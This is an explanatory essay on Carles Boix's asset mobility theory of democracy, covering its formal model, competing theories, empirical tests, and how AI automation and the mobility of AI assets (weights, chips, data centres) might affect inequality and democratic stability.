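# Boix's asset mobility thesis and what AI might mean for democracy

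## What does Boix's theory say, and how does the model work?

Boix's asset mobility thesis is a theory in political economy about why some countries become and remain democracies while others do not. In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), the political scientist Carles Boix treated the choice of regime as a dispute over taxes. A majority of voters can tax the rich, so the rich will accept elections only if they expect those taxes to be low. Taxes are low where wealth is fairly equal or where the rich can move their wealth out of the tax collector's reach. Writers on AI have since borrowed this reasoning because AI may change who owns wealth and how easily it moves.

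Boix set out to explain why rich countries tend to be democracies. In *Democracy and Inequality*, a working paper that preceded the book, Boix (2001) called this correlation arguably the best-established finding in comparative politics, but nobody had properly explained it. Scholars had pointed to a growing middle class, changing values and the decline of farming, but these were mostly conjectures that they never tested directly. Their samples also went back no further than the late nineteenth century, which left out some cases that don't fit the pattern. Several Greek city-states, the Swiss cantons of the late Middle Ages, and the farming societies of Norway and the American Northeast in the early 1800s were all at least partly democratic before they had much industry. The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf don't fit either, because they are rich but autocratic.

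### The thesis

Most of Boix's argument depends on asset specificity, written σ, which is the share of its value that an asset loses when its owner moves it abroad. σ is close to 1 for a farm, because land can't be moved, and close to 0 for money in a bank. Asset mobility is the opposite of specificity. The more easily owners can move or hide an asset to escape taxation, the more mobile it is.

The theory also has to cover both transitions, which are changes from dictatorship to democracy, and breakdowns, which are changes from democracy to dictatorship. Argentina has had several of each, as the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson recount in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000). Universal male suffrage took effect there in 1912, and a coup ended it in 1930. Democracy returned in 1946 and lasted until a coup in 1955, returned in 1973 and lasted until another coup in 1976, and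 returned again in 1983.

Boix argues that either low inequality or mobile capital can make democracy acceptable to the rich. In *Empirical Evidence*, the book's second chapter, he explains that when inequality is low, the poor ask for little and the rich can bear the taxes that democracy brings. As capital becomes less specific, and so easier to move, the threat of expropriation fades and its owners come to accept democracy. He expects dictatorship in highly unequal countries whose wealth is mostly immobile, where the poor also tend to rebel.

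In Boix's theory, either equal or mobile wealth can support democracy, but summaries of the book often present both as necessary. That much stricter version would exclude the cases Boix most wanted to explain. Norwegian farmers, for example, could not move their land, but according to the theory they were early democrats because so many of them owned land.

In Boix's theory, rich countries are usually democracies because economic development moves wealth out of fields and into factories, finance and skills, and often spreads it more widely too. Oil makes a country rich without doing either. The wealth stays in the ground, and the income from it is largely rent, meaning income from controlling a scarce asset beyond what is needed to keep it in use.

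### The two-class model

The simplest version of the model has two classes, rich and poor. Each person owns some capital, k, which earns an income of k at home and k(1 − σ) abroad. The average holding is 1. A democratic government takes a share τ of everybody's income and divides the proceeds equally. Taxes also discourage work and investment, and in the model the resulting loss grows with the square of the tax rate. Each person therefore gets back τ − τ²/2.

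In a majority vote, the median voter, the person in the middle of the income ranking, decides the tax rate τ. The poor outnumber the rich, so this voter is poor. Raising the rate slightly costs a poor voter k(poor) in tax and brings in 1 − τ in transfers. The voter therefore prefers the rate at which the two are equal, τ = 1 − k(poor). The further the median voter falls below the average, the higher the tax, and if everyone owns the same amount, the tax is zero. Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard worked out this logic in 1981, and most later theories of democracy and redistribution start from it.

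Exit puts a second ceiling on the rate. A rich owner keeps (1 − τ)k(rich) by staying and (1 − σ)k(rich) by moving the capital abroad, so the capital leaves as soon as τ is higher than σ. The median voter knows this and never goes above σ. The tax rate under democracy is whichever ceiling is lower:

τ* = min[1 − k(poor), σ]

The model makes the odd assumption that an owner who has sent capital abroad still collects transfers at home, so transfers drop out of the owner's comparison. Boix, in *Economic Roots of Civil Wars and Revolutions in the Contemporary World* (2008), which extends the model to political violence, says that removing this assumption complicates the algebra slightly and changes nothing else.

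Finally, the rich decide whether to allow elections. If they refuse, they pay no tax, but each pays ρ, the cost of keeping the majority from voting, and is left with k(rich) − ρ. If they allow elections, each ends up with (1 − τ)k(rich) + τ − τ²/2. Subtracting this from k(rich) gives the cost of democracy to a rich person, τ(k(rich) − 1) + τ²/2. The rich accept democracy when that cost is below ρ.

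Suppose that in a hypothetical country, 80% of people are poor and own 0.5 each, while 20% are rich and own 3 each, so the average is 1. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.4. Repression costs each rich person 0.6.

If wealth is mostly land, with σ = 0.9, the exit ceiling is too high to matter and the median voter chooses a tax of 0.5. A rich person pays 1.5, gets back 0.375 and has 1.875 left. Repression would leave 2.4, so the rich repress. If inequality stays the same but σ falls to 0.1, the poor would still prefer a tax of 0.5, but any tax above 0.1 would drive the capital abroad and leave them with only their own holdings of 0.5 each. They settle for 0.1, and the rich accept democracy. In the third column, wealth is again mostly land, but holdings are more equal, at 0.8 for the poor and 1.8 for the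 rich, which lowers the Gini coefficient to 0.16.

| | Unequal, immobile | Unequal, mobile | More equal, immobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings (poor / rich) | 0.5 / 3 | 0.5 / 3 | 0.8 / 1.8 |
| Asset specificity σ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Tax rate under democracy τ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Transfer per head | 0.375 | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| Cost of democracy to each rich person | 1.125 | 0.205 | 0.18 |
| Gain from democracy to each poor person | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.02 |
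| Cost of repression ρ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| What the rich choose | Repression | Democracy | Democracy |

The second and third columns illustrate the either/or thesis. In each, a large enough change in one variable rescues democracy while the other stays the same.

If anything, the model understates how much landowners would lose. It assumes that taxing land wastes as much as taxing money, which is why the rate in the first column stops at 0.5. But land does not shrink when the government taxes it, and Boix argued in the working paper that taxes on land and natural resources can come close to expropriation. With no waste, the median voter in the first column would raise the rate to the exit ceiling of 0.9, and each landowner would lose 1.8.

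Mobility also reduces what the poor gain from democracy. In the table, a poor person gains 0.045 from democracy in the mobile economy, but would gain 0.125 in the landed economy if the landowners allowed a vote. Mobile wealth therefore makes democracy safer but less redistributive, and the rich in the second column remain about five times as well off as the poor after taxes and transfers. The poor do best at an intermediate level of mobility. With these numbers the rich will tolerate a tax of up to about 0.28, so a σ of 0.28 gives each poor person roughly 0.10 without leading the rich to repress. Mobility beyond that point leaves the poor with less money, and its only benefit to them is some protection in case repression becomes cheaper.

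### When the poor organise

The third variable is the balance of political power, which enters the model through ρ. Unions, parties and protest movements make it harder to keep the majority from voting. In Boix's theory, whether this helps democracy depends on the economy.

Suppose the poor in the unequal society organise and raise ρ from 0.6 to 1.0. If σ is 0.4, democracy costs each rich person 0.88. That is more than the old ρ but less than the new one, so the rich stop repressing and accept democracy. If σ is 0.9, democracy costs them 1.125, which is still more than ρ, so they keep repressing. But the poor are now organised, and the result is revolution or civil war. By seizing everything, the poor could have 1.25 each instead of 0.5, before subtracting what the fighting destroys.

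Boix developed this part of the theory in the 2008 article, where he predicts organised violence mainly where inequality is high and wealth is mostly immobile. Rebels can seize and hold a plantation or a mine, but financial wealth is likely to be gone before they reach the capital. He argues that violence depends not only on grievance but also on whether challengers can organise and how well the state controls its territory.

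The game in the 2001 paper has three classes, since real politics has more than two. The rich move first. They can repress everybody, ally with the middle class against the poor, or repress nobody. The middle class responds, and then the poor decide whether to fight. The game allows for a limited democracy in which the rich and the middle class vote and the poor do not, and the middle class likes that arrangement best. Organisation also has a second, opposing role in the paper. Democracy costs the rich less when a party or union can credibly hold its voters to moderate demands, and Boix expected economic growth to help democracy only where such organisations exist.

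### The disagreement with Acemoglu and Robinson

The best-known rival theory, from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), shares most of these parts but reaches a different conclusion about inequality. Boix argues that more equality always makes a transition to democracy more likely, while Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a transition is most likely at middling levels of inequality.

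In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites give up power only when the threat of revolution forces them to. The poor can pose that threat briefly during a crisis, such as a depression or a lost war. The elite could promise to share more income, but they could break that promise once the crisis passed. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because it changes who sets future taxes. In a very equal society, the poor have little to gain from revolt, so the threat is weak and the elite can keep power by making small concessions. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is one reason democracy came late to South Korea and Taiwan and has not fully arrived in Singapore. In a very unequal society, the threat is real, but democracy would cost the elite so much that they use repression instead. Britain and Argentina around 1900 had levels of inequality between these extremes.

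The two theories differ on what dictatorship costs the rich when nobody is challenging it. In Boix's model, the rich pay ρ whenever they exclude the majority. In the third column of the table, they would have to pay 0.6 to avoid losing 0.18, so they allow elections without being forced to. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an unchallenged dictatorship costs them nothing, so the same rich people would keep power to avoid the loss of 0.18. Singapore looks more like Acemoglu and Robinson's case than Boix's, but many autocracies pay for police and censors even in quiet years, so neither assumption can be right everywhere.

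Acemoglu and Robinson describe Boix's model as a simple static version of their own, which is fair, if incomplete. In Boix's 2008 version, people live for one period and leave nothing to their children, so there is no future in which anyone could break a promise, and democracy isn't needed to prevent that.

The theories agree on much else. Both expect inequality to make an existing democracy more likely to collapse, since heavy redistribution gives the rich a reason to back a coup. Both also expect landowners to be democracy's strongest opponents, because land is easy to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson add two more reasons: turmoil damages farms less than factories, which need cooperative workers and functioning trade, and agriculture lends itself to forced labour, which voters would abolish. They note that Russia, Mexico, China and Vietnam were all mainly agrarian when they had their revolutions.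 They also warn that inequality in their theory means the gap between the groups in conflict, which a country's Gini coefficient may measure badly.

### South Africa

The end of apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule, is a useful case because the country's elite held different kinds of wealth. Afrikaner farmers' wealth was in land, while the financial and industrial elites could move much of theirs. Boix's theory implies that the farmers had strong reason to defend the regime and that the owners of mobile capital could accept its end.

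According to Biniam Bedasso's *Political transition in a small open economy* (2014), Afrikaners accumulated capital quickly after the Second World War, and their wealth became more varied and easier to move. By the 1980s, world financial markets were also more open to this wealth. But a good part of the economy still depended on mining, whose assets could not be moved, so the elite could threaten to withdraw only some of its capital.

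Bedasso's formal model follows Acemoglu and Robinson's but replaces the coup with capital flight. One of its results weakens Boix's either/or thesis. In Boix's model, the median voter always keeps taxes low enough to stop capital from leaving. In Bedasso's, a very poor majority may prefer to let the rich go and take over whatever they leave behind, even if that is not much. High mobility combined with extreme inequality can then produce democracy with capital flight, and taxes stay low only if the majority is not too desperate. South Africa's majority was less desperate in the 1980s than before. African workers' real earnings in manufacturing had risen by almost 40% between 1970 and 1976.

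The political scientist Elisabeth Jean Wood, in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), emphasizes popular unrest instead. Strikes in the early 1970s, the Soweto protests of 1976 and the township uprisings of 1984 to 1986 made apartheid steadily more expensive. Growing numbers of business executives opened talks with the African National Congress in response to that pressure and to the sanctions that followed the repression. In Boix's terms, the cost of repression, ρ, rose. But one part of her account does not fit his model. English-speaking business owners, who held much of the mobile wealth, had for decades backed controls on where Africans could live and work, the ban on black trade unions and the denial of the vote. Those measures kept wages down. The model treats repression only as an expense, but in South Africa it was also a source of profit, so owning mobile capital was not enough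 to make people support democracy.

Inequality, mobility and the cost of repression all changed in ways that favoured democracy during the last two decades of apartheid, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Wood describes the transition as a bargain in which economic elites accepted elections in return for constitutional protection of the existing distribution of wealth. Twenty years later, Bedasso noted that South Africa's democracy had suffered neither a coup nor a mass flight of capital, though the country was still highly unequal.

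## Does the evidence support the theory?

Boix tested the theory on two data sets that follow many countries over many years. The first runs from 1950 to 1990, and the 2001 working paper reports an early version of it. Boix started with 587 comparable Gini coefficients from a collection of income data by the economists Klaus Deininger and Lyn Squire. He then estimated how well inequality and income per head predict the share of the previous five years that a country had spent as a democracy. The data cover a dozen to twenty countries in the 1950s and more than fifty by the 1980s.

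Boix estimated that a country with the sample's median income, $2,000 per head in 1985 prices, has a 29% chance of stable democracy at a Gini of 0.7 and a 49% chance at 0.2. Those Ginis are extreme, and the highest in the data was 0.66, for Zimbabwe in 1950. The average Gini was 0.34 in countries with incomes above $10,000 and about 0.43 in those below $5,000. In Boix's equation, a gap of that size changes the chance of democracy by less than 3 percentage points, while raising income from $1,000 to $10,000 with the Gini held at 0.4 increases it from 32% to 66%. Inequality therefore accounts for little of the correlation between wealth and democracy that Boix wanted to explain. If his theory explains the rest, it must be because richer countries have more mobile wealth.

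The effect of inequality remained when Boix added other variables. When he controlled for differences between world regions, the effect of inequality stayed the same, but the effect of income nearly disappeared.

In the book, Boix estimated transitions and breakdowns separately and added a second panel starting in 1850. Gini coefficients don't exist for most of that period, so he relied on how widely people owned rural property and on human capital (education and skills), which he counts as fairly mobile.

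Equality and democracy could also go together because democracies make their citizens more equal. Boix tested this by looking at which came first. In Britain, Denmark, Germany and Norway, the share of income going to the richest tenth had fallen well below its late nineteenth-century level before universal suffrage arrived during or after the First World War. In Spain, rapid growth and migration to the cities narrowed regional income gaps in the 1960s, before the successful transition to democracy in the late 1970s. But unions were also growing in some countries as inequality fell. German unions had 12% of the workforce in 1910 and about 48% in 1930, and Belgian unions grew from under 6% to over 40% of non-farm workers between 1910 and 1920. In Boix's model, stronger unions raise ρ, the cost of repression, which could have brought democracy even if inequality had stayed the same.

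The book's third chapter compares cantons within Switzerland and states within the United States over three centuries. Comparing places within one country avoids many of the differences that separate countries such as Norway and Nigeria. In the nineteenth century, the fairly equal farming states of the American Northeast had working democracies and the plantation South did not. Boix argued in the working paper that the northern democracies depended on a loose federation, because a centralised tax system would have tied them to the South's inequality and given richer regions a reason to oppose democracy for the whole country.

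### Inequality and the two kinds of regime change

The working paper's five-year score combines two possible effects of inequality, keeping dictatorships from democratising and bringing down democracies. The political scientist Christian Houle separated them in *Inequality and Democracy* (2009), measuring inequality by the share of industrial income that goes to the owners of capital. He found that inequality makes democracies more likely to break down but has no clear effect on whether dictatorships democratise. He argued that inequality in a dictatorship gives the poor more to gain from democracy but also gives the rich more to lose.

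Houle's results support the prediction that Boix shares with Acemoglu and Robinson, that inequality endangers existing democracies. They support neither theory's prediction about transitions.

Ben Ansell and David Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratization* (2010), argued that researchers had failed to distinguish land inequality from income inequality. Autocracies with very unequal landholding are less likely to democratise, but those with high income inequality are more likely to. They explain this by conflict between elites rather than between rich and poor. Industry creates manufacturers and merchants who have money but little political power. These new elites fear that the existing rulers will take their wealth, so they want a parliament that can protect their property.

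The growth of such a group can raise the Gini coefficient. If 100 people each earn 1 and ten of them become manufacturers earning 5, the Gini rises from 0 to about 0.26, and the country now has ten people with a strong reason to demand representation. Boix's three-class game also has a rising middle class that wins the vote, but he treats its rise as a move towards equality. So his theory fits the evidence on land inequality well but fits the evidence on income inequality, the kind his 1950–90 panel measured, badly.

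### Who fights over regimes

Correlations like these don't show whether anybody was fighting over redistribution when regimes changed. To find out, Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, took every transition and breakdown between 1980 and 2000 in two standard data sets and reconstructed the sequence of decisions that led to each one. They counted a transition as a case of distributive conflict if it even loosely followed the path in the theories, in which poorer groups mobilise over their grievances and the elite gives way.

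Between 55% and 58% of transitions met this generous definition. When Haggard and Kaufman counted only countries that reached a higher score for democracy, the figure fell to 48% or 42%, depending on the cut-off. About 30% of all transitions took place in the most unequal third of countries, where Boix, like Acemoglu and Robinson, expects elites to repress. Most of those transitions involved distributive conflict.

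In some of the remaining transitions, foreign powers forced the change, and in others a group within the elite saw an advantage in opening up the system. Other rulers gave up power under little pressure from below because they expected to design institutions that would protect their wealth. These last cases can fit Boix's model, in which the rich accept elections voluntarily if they expect low taxes. Haggard and Kaufman instead read Boix as requiring pressure from below, with some reason, because his book describes how workers make repression harder by organising. Foreign intervention is harder to fit into either reading. It may have been unusually important in these two decades, because dictators lost patrons when the Cold War ended.

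The theory explains democratic breakdowns less well. Fewer than a third of them involved elites defending themselves against the majority. More often, conflicts within the elite or the armed forces ended in a coup, and in several cases a populist promising more redistribution overthrew the democracy. Haggard and Kaufman also found little relationship between inequality and breakdown, contrary to Houle, though there were few breakdowns to compare in the two decades they studied.

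Dan Slater, Benjamin Smith and Gautam Nair made a similar objection about postcolonial countries in *Economic Origins of Democratic Breakdown?* (2014). Many of these states were too weak to tax the rich heavily, and soldiers, rather than frightened property owners, usually overthrew their democracies. Slater, Smith and Nair argue that state weakness made these democracies fragile, whereas in Boix's model a government that can't collect taxes should reassure the rich and make democracy safer.

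### What owners fear

Owners of wealth might still fear democracy even where they did not organise the coup. Financial markets can help test this because prices reflect what investors expect. The political scientists Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt studied government bonds in 26 countries in Europe and the Americas between 1800 and 1920. According to Broadstreet's *How Did Democracy Emerge?*, investors saw wider suffrage as a threat to repayment. They did not see the creation of parliaments that way, because parliaments gave power to commercial elites who had a stake in the debt.

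The most extensive test of this kind uses share prices. In *Who values democracy?*, Miller (2026) followed stock markets in 90 countries over two centuries and found that investors demand much higher returns during democratisations, with an increase about as large as in financial crises. The 2023 draft measured this mainly with the dividend yield, which is a year's dividends divided by the share price, so it rises when prices fall. Yields rose by about 20% over the five years before a democratisation began. Neither GDP nor dividends fell in the five years after it began, so a coming recession doesn't explain the drop in prices. Moves from democracy to autocracy had a much smaller effect.

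Countries often democratise in troubled times, so Miller also looked for a cause of democratisation outside the economy. Between 1959 and 1963, Pope John XXIII moved the Catholic Church towards support for democracy. Catholic countries made up 25% of autocracies in 1963 but 55% of successful democratisations over the next twenty years. Share prices in Catholic autocracies fell during the change in doctrine. Afterwards, their shares returned about 6 to 11 percentage points a year more than shares in the comparison countries, as one would expect if investors wanted compensation for a new risk. The sample has only nine Catholic autocracies, and methods that give less weight to outliers reduce the estimate to between 4 and 7 points.

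We can check whether the investors were right by comparing countries where democratisation succeeded with countries where it failed, as Miller did. Over the following twenty years, success raised government revenue by 4.8 percentage points of GDP and labour's share of income by 6.7 points, and lowered the Gini coefficient by 2.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Much of the difference in labour's share came from its fall in the countries where democratisation failed.

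Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors had been more sceptical in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), finding that democracy raises tax revenue but has no robust effect on inequality. Miller points out that the 2015 estimates of the long-run fall in inequality are similar in size to the later ones, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

A fall of 2.3 points is small compared with the baseline example, where landowners repressed because a tax of 0.5 would have cut the Gini from 40 to 23 on the same scale. In the two versions of the economy where the rich accept democracy, the Gini falls by only 3 or 4 points. The theory therefore predicts modest redistribution after real transitions, because countries where voters would redistribute a lot tend to remain dictatorships. This is a fair defence of Boix, but it makes the theory hard to refute with data on what happened after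 democratisation, since the theory is consistent with both a large fall in inequality, which would justify the owners' fears, and a small one, which would explain why they gave in.

Taxes are also only part of what owners stand to lose. The abstract of Miller's published version, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, attributes about half of the market effect to higher taxes and lower inequality, and the rest to greater competition between firms and more equal government spending. Autocracies often protect established companies from new rivals and direct public money to their owners. An owner can move money abroad but not a protected position in the home market, so Boix's measure of mobility can miss a large part of what the rich are defending.

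### Does mobility matter?

Researchers have tested this part of the theory least directly. Boix pointed to historical examples in which commercial Athens was partly democratic while Sparta was a harsh tyranny, and early parliaments survived in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries in the trading regions between Flanders and northern Italy. But these places differed from their neighbours in many ways besides the mobility of their wealth.

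His statistics don't measure mobility either. They describe what a country produces or what its people know, not whether owners can get their wealth out. In the working paper, Boix used the concentration of production in a few sectors, reasoning that capital has fewer alternative uses where one industry dominates. That measure had no detectable effect by itself and was significant only when tested together with oil exports. Farming's share of the economy also had no detectable effect, and average schooling mattered in one version of the test but not in another. Each of these factors could also affect democracy for reasons unrelated to mobility. For example, educated people may be better at organising, and oil may free a government from the need to tax its people.

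Freeman and Quinn (2012), in *The Economic Origins of Democracy Reconsidered*, came closer to a direct test by comparing autocracies open to international finance with those closed to it. They argued that an elite with investments in many countries has less at stake in any one of them and is less able to organise against democracy. Financial openness changes the position even of landowners, who can't move a farm abroad but can sell it to a foreigner and invest the money elsewhere. They have to sell before buyers expect heavy taxes, however, because those buyers will pay less.

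Freeman and Quinn's results, from the decades after the Second World War, give each theory some support. In financially closed autocracies, democratisation was most likely at middling levels of inequality, as Acemoglu and Robinson predict. In open ones, it became more likely as inequality rose. On this evidence, Boix was right that mobile wealth makes elites in unequal countries readier to accept democracy. But his model doesn't explain why unequal open autocracies should democratise more often than equal ones. In the model, mobility can make the rich less afraid of inequality's consequences, but it never makes inequality raise the chance of democratisation. Ansell and Samuels's account of rising elites might explain the pattern, or the poor majority in unequal countries might have more reason to protest.

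The expectation of democracy can also cause financial openness. Pond (2018) argues in *Financial Liberalization* that autocrats open their financial systems for two opposite reasons. Some want to improve the economy so that people have less reason to revolt, which helps the dictatorship last. Others see that they can't stay in power and open the borders to capital so that the elite can protect its wealth before democracy arrives. The second group's behaviour fits Boix's theory, but it means that a correlation between open finance and democratisation would overstate how much openness helps bring democracy about.

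The model also leaves out foreign taxes, although the countries that receive capital tax it too. If f is the foreign tax rate, an owner who leaves keeps (1 − f)(1 − σ) of each unit of income, and the tax rate under democracy becomes:

τ* = min[1 − k(poor), 1 − (1 − f)(1 − σ)]

In the unequal, mobile economy from the baseline example, σ is 0.1 and the rich accepted democracy at a tax of 0.1. If the foreign tax is 30%, an owner who leaves keeps 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so voters at home can charge up to 0.37 before anyone leaves. Democracy now costs each rich person about 0.81. Repression still costs 0.6, so the rich repress again. With these numbers, they choose repression whenever the foreign tax is above about 20%.

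People whose wealth is easy to move can still fear democracy if every place they could send it would tax it too. If they can use a tax haven or hide the money from the foreign government, mobility reduces their fear, as Boix's theory predicts. A good test of the theory would have to measure the tax owners would actually pay after moving their wealth, which financial openness alone doesn't capture.

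### Erosion by elected leaders

Boix wrote about coups and disputes over who may vote. Many democracies now face a different danger, in which an elected leader attacks the press, the courts or the electoral authorities while elections continue. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article published by the American Federation of Teachers, points out that older explanations of democratic decay emphasised poverty and a recent transition to democracy, neither of which applies to the United States.

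Inequality may be a better guide than asset mobility to where democracy erodes. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes 2024), a large cross-national study, found that inequality is one of the strongest predictors of erosion. Boix also argues that unequal democracies are in danger, but he sees the rich as the threat. Leaders who erode democracy from office, however, came to power with the votes of many people who, in his model, should defend it. These leaders may also promise those voters more redistribution, as some of the populists in Haggard and Kaufman's cases did. The model also distinguishes only between the poor having the vote and not having it, so it cannot describe a government that lets everyone vote but makes itself hard to remove.

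The United States is also an awkward case for the either/or thesis. Much American wealth is financial and easy to move, so under the thesis high inequality should do little harm to democracy there. If inequality does harm democracy anyway, the reason is probably something other than owners' fear of taxes. Haggard and Kaufman had already suggested that inequality might destabilise democracies in ways that the redistributive theories leave out.

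## Would AI make wealth easier or harder to tax?

*AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix 2021), a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, applies Boix's theory to AI. He expects AI to make wealth harder to tax, which in his theory helps democracy, but also much less equally distributed, which harms it. He thinks rich democracies will probably survive both changes and is more worried about poorer countries.

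### Two scenarios

Boix starts with the kind of worker that owners of capital need. The first factories needed unskilled workers and paid them badly. The Gini coefficient in industrial countries was around 0.5 in the late nineteenth century. Assembly lines then needed workers with some skill, and wages rose. The Gini fell to about 0.3 during the twentieth century, and democracy became secure in the advanced economies. Computers later benefited graduates more than other workers. Between 1975 and 2016, American labour productivity doubled while median earnings stayed flat.

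Under what Boix calls quasi-automation, AI replaces all workers except the very highly skilled. Under full automation, it replaces them too, and all income from production goes to the owners of capital. In 2021 he considered quasi-automation more likely, citing Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2017 estimate that jobs involving new ideas were hard to computerise. That estimate looks less plausible now that AI does a good deal of expert work in programming and mathematics. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023), Boix cited surveys in which AI experts gave even odds that human labour would become technologically redundant between 2040 and the early 2060s, though he added that such forecasts have a poor record.

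His expectations for the two scenarios are as follows.

| | Quasi-automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | Gain | Gain strongly |
| Highly educated workers | Gain | Lose |
| Other workers | Lose | Lose |
| Average income | Higher in advanced economies, unchanged or lower in poorer ones | Same |
| Inequality | High | Extremely high if capital is expensive |
| Asset specificity σ | Declines | Declines steeply |

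The condition on inequality matters because the price of AI will affect how many people own it. If AI becomes cheap, almost anybody could set up an automated workshop, and Boix imagines an economy of small owners like the craftsmen of European towns before the industrial revolution. If it stays expensive, a few people will own it. Frontier AI is expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that the hardware for a single computing site, xAI's Colossus, cost about $7 billion.

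Boix gives only a brief reason for the last row, though a lot depends on whether it is right. He seems to assume that companies can use digital know-how anywhere, and concludes that governments will struggle to control it across borders.

### Automation in the model

Suppose automation leaves each poor person in the baseline example with 0.1 and each rich person with 4.6, while the average stays at 1. The Gini coefficient then rises from 0.4 to 0.72. These numbers, like the others in this section, illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

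If σ is 0.1, the median voter would like a tax of 0.9 but can charge only 0.1. Democracy survives because it costs each rich person 0.365, less than the 0.6 that repression costs. But each poor person gets only about 0.185, compared with 0.545 in the same mobile economy before automation. Total output would have to almost triple for the poor to be as well off as they were before automation. If σ is 0.9, democracy costs each rich person 3.645, so the rich repress.

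Automation also narrows the range in which democracy is safe. The highest tax rate the rich would tolerate falls from about 0.28 to about 0.16, because the same rate takes more from them and returns no more in transfers. So in a highly automated economy, democracy survives only if AI wealth is very mobile.

### Which AI assets can move?

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and copying it abroad costs almost nothing. By that measure its σ is close to 0. But weights earn money only when a company runs them on large numbers of chips and sells the output, and a government can interfere with both. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result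 as licensing in practice. A government that can stop the sale of a model is also in a good position to tax it.

Staff can take their knowledge to another country, but American researchers would not fully escape US taxes, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Staff who moved would also need computing power when they arrived.

A company can move much of its profit to a low-tax country without moving its engineers or machines, by assigning its software to a subsidiary there. Changing the company's nationality is harder. The US still taxes a company as American after it moves its headquarters abroad if the same shareholders own at least 80% of it.

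Governments have tried to tax these profits, with limited success. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, which would have weakened companies' threat to leave. But in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from its main provisions. Some governments instead tax what digital companies earn from local users, who don't move when the company does. Canada dropped its version that same month, just before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. In both cases the companies' home government protected them without their having to move anything, a possibility Boix's model doesn't include.

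Chips are valuable and small enough to smuggle. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were moving computers containing its chips, PBS News reported. But legal exports of advanced chips to China need a licence, and in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain Chinese sales in return for export licences. In the model, if owners must pay a similar 15% charge to take out an asset with a σ of 0.1, voters can tax it at up to 0.235 before it leaves, instead of 0.1. In the automated economy, that increase would be enough to make the rich choose repression.

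Companies can't move data centres once they've built them, though they can move the chips inside. About 75% of the AI supercomputer performance that Pilz and colleagues recorded was in the United States and 15% was in China. Data centres also have to be where there is enough power, and the Colossus supercomputer alone needed about 300 megawatts. Asianet Newsable reported that, according to the International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook, planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support. A place with spare power can therefore charge AI companies for something they can't easily find elsewhere.

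But a company that can't move an existing data centre can still choose where to build the next one. Suppose σ is 0.9 for sites already running and 0.1 for the money that would pay for new ones. At a tax of 0.5, the owners keep the old sites open but build no new ones there. If a fifth of the remaining capacity wears out or becomes obsolete each year, only about half is left after three years. Farmland lasts for generations, so a government can go on taxing it, whereas heavy taxes on AI would raise a lot at first and much less later. Patient voters would therefore keep the tax lower, but a desperate majority might tax heavily anyway, like the one in Bedasso's model of South Africa.

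Boix's assumption therefore fits the United States least well. Most of the computing power is there, along with many of the leading companies and the officials who decide what may leave. Most other countries will struggle to tax AI wealth because little of it was ever on their territory.

### Are rich democracies safe?

If American owners can't count on moving their wealth, Boix's optimism about rich democracies depends on his other two reasons, high income and elections.

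Boix expects the rich in a wealthy country to mind taxes less, because extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. Extreme poverty, once a main source of riots and coups, has also largely disappeared. Over 90% of people in Europe and North America now have incomes that would have put them in the top 5% there in the early nineteenth century.

The two-class model leaves out the first effect, which may be weak. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), by Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, whom Boix cites, estimates how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. Its central estimate implies that doubling everyone's income would make a given tax rate only about a sixth less painful. Boix and two colleagues found, in data going back to 1900, that high income cancels the harm inequality does to democratic stability. But the high-income countries in the data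 Boix plotted in 2023 have Gini coefficients between 20 and 45 on the 100-point scale, while the automated economy above would score 72. We therefore can't tell from history whether high income would still offset the harm from inequality that extreme.

His most striking evidence is that none of the 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007 happened in a country with an income above $10,000 per head, apparently in 1996 dollars, and half happened below $2,500. Boix concluded that democracy had never died in a wealthy country, but Turkey was already a counterexample when he wrote. The Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?* dates the end of Turkish democracy to 2016 and puts the country's income the year before at $26,600 in 2018 dollars. Adjusted for American inflation, Boix's threshold is about $16,000 in the same dollars. Brownlee pointed out in *Why Turkey's authoritarian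 descent shakes up democratic theory* (2016) that an alliance between the poor and the middle class supported President Erdoğan, so this was not a case of the rich escaping redistribution either.

Higher income still protects democracies a lot. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, estimated that an average democracy has a 60% chance of lasting twenty years at an income of $5,000 per head, 75% at $10,000 and 97% at $20,000. These income figures exclude oil and mineral rents.

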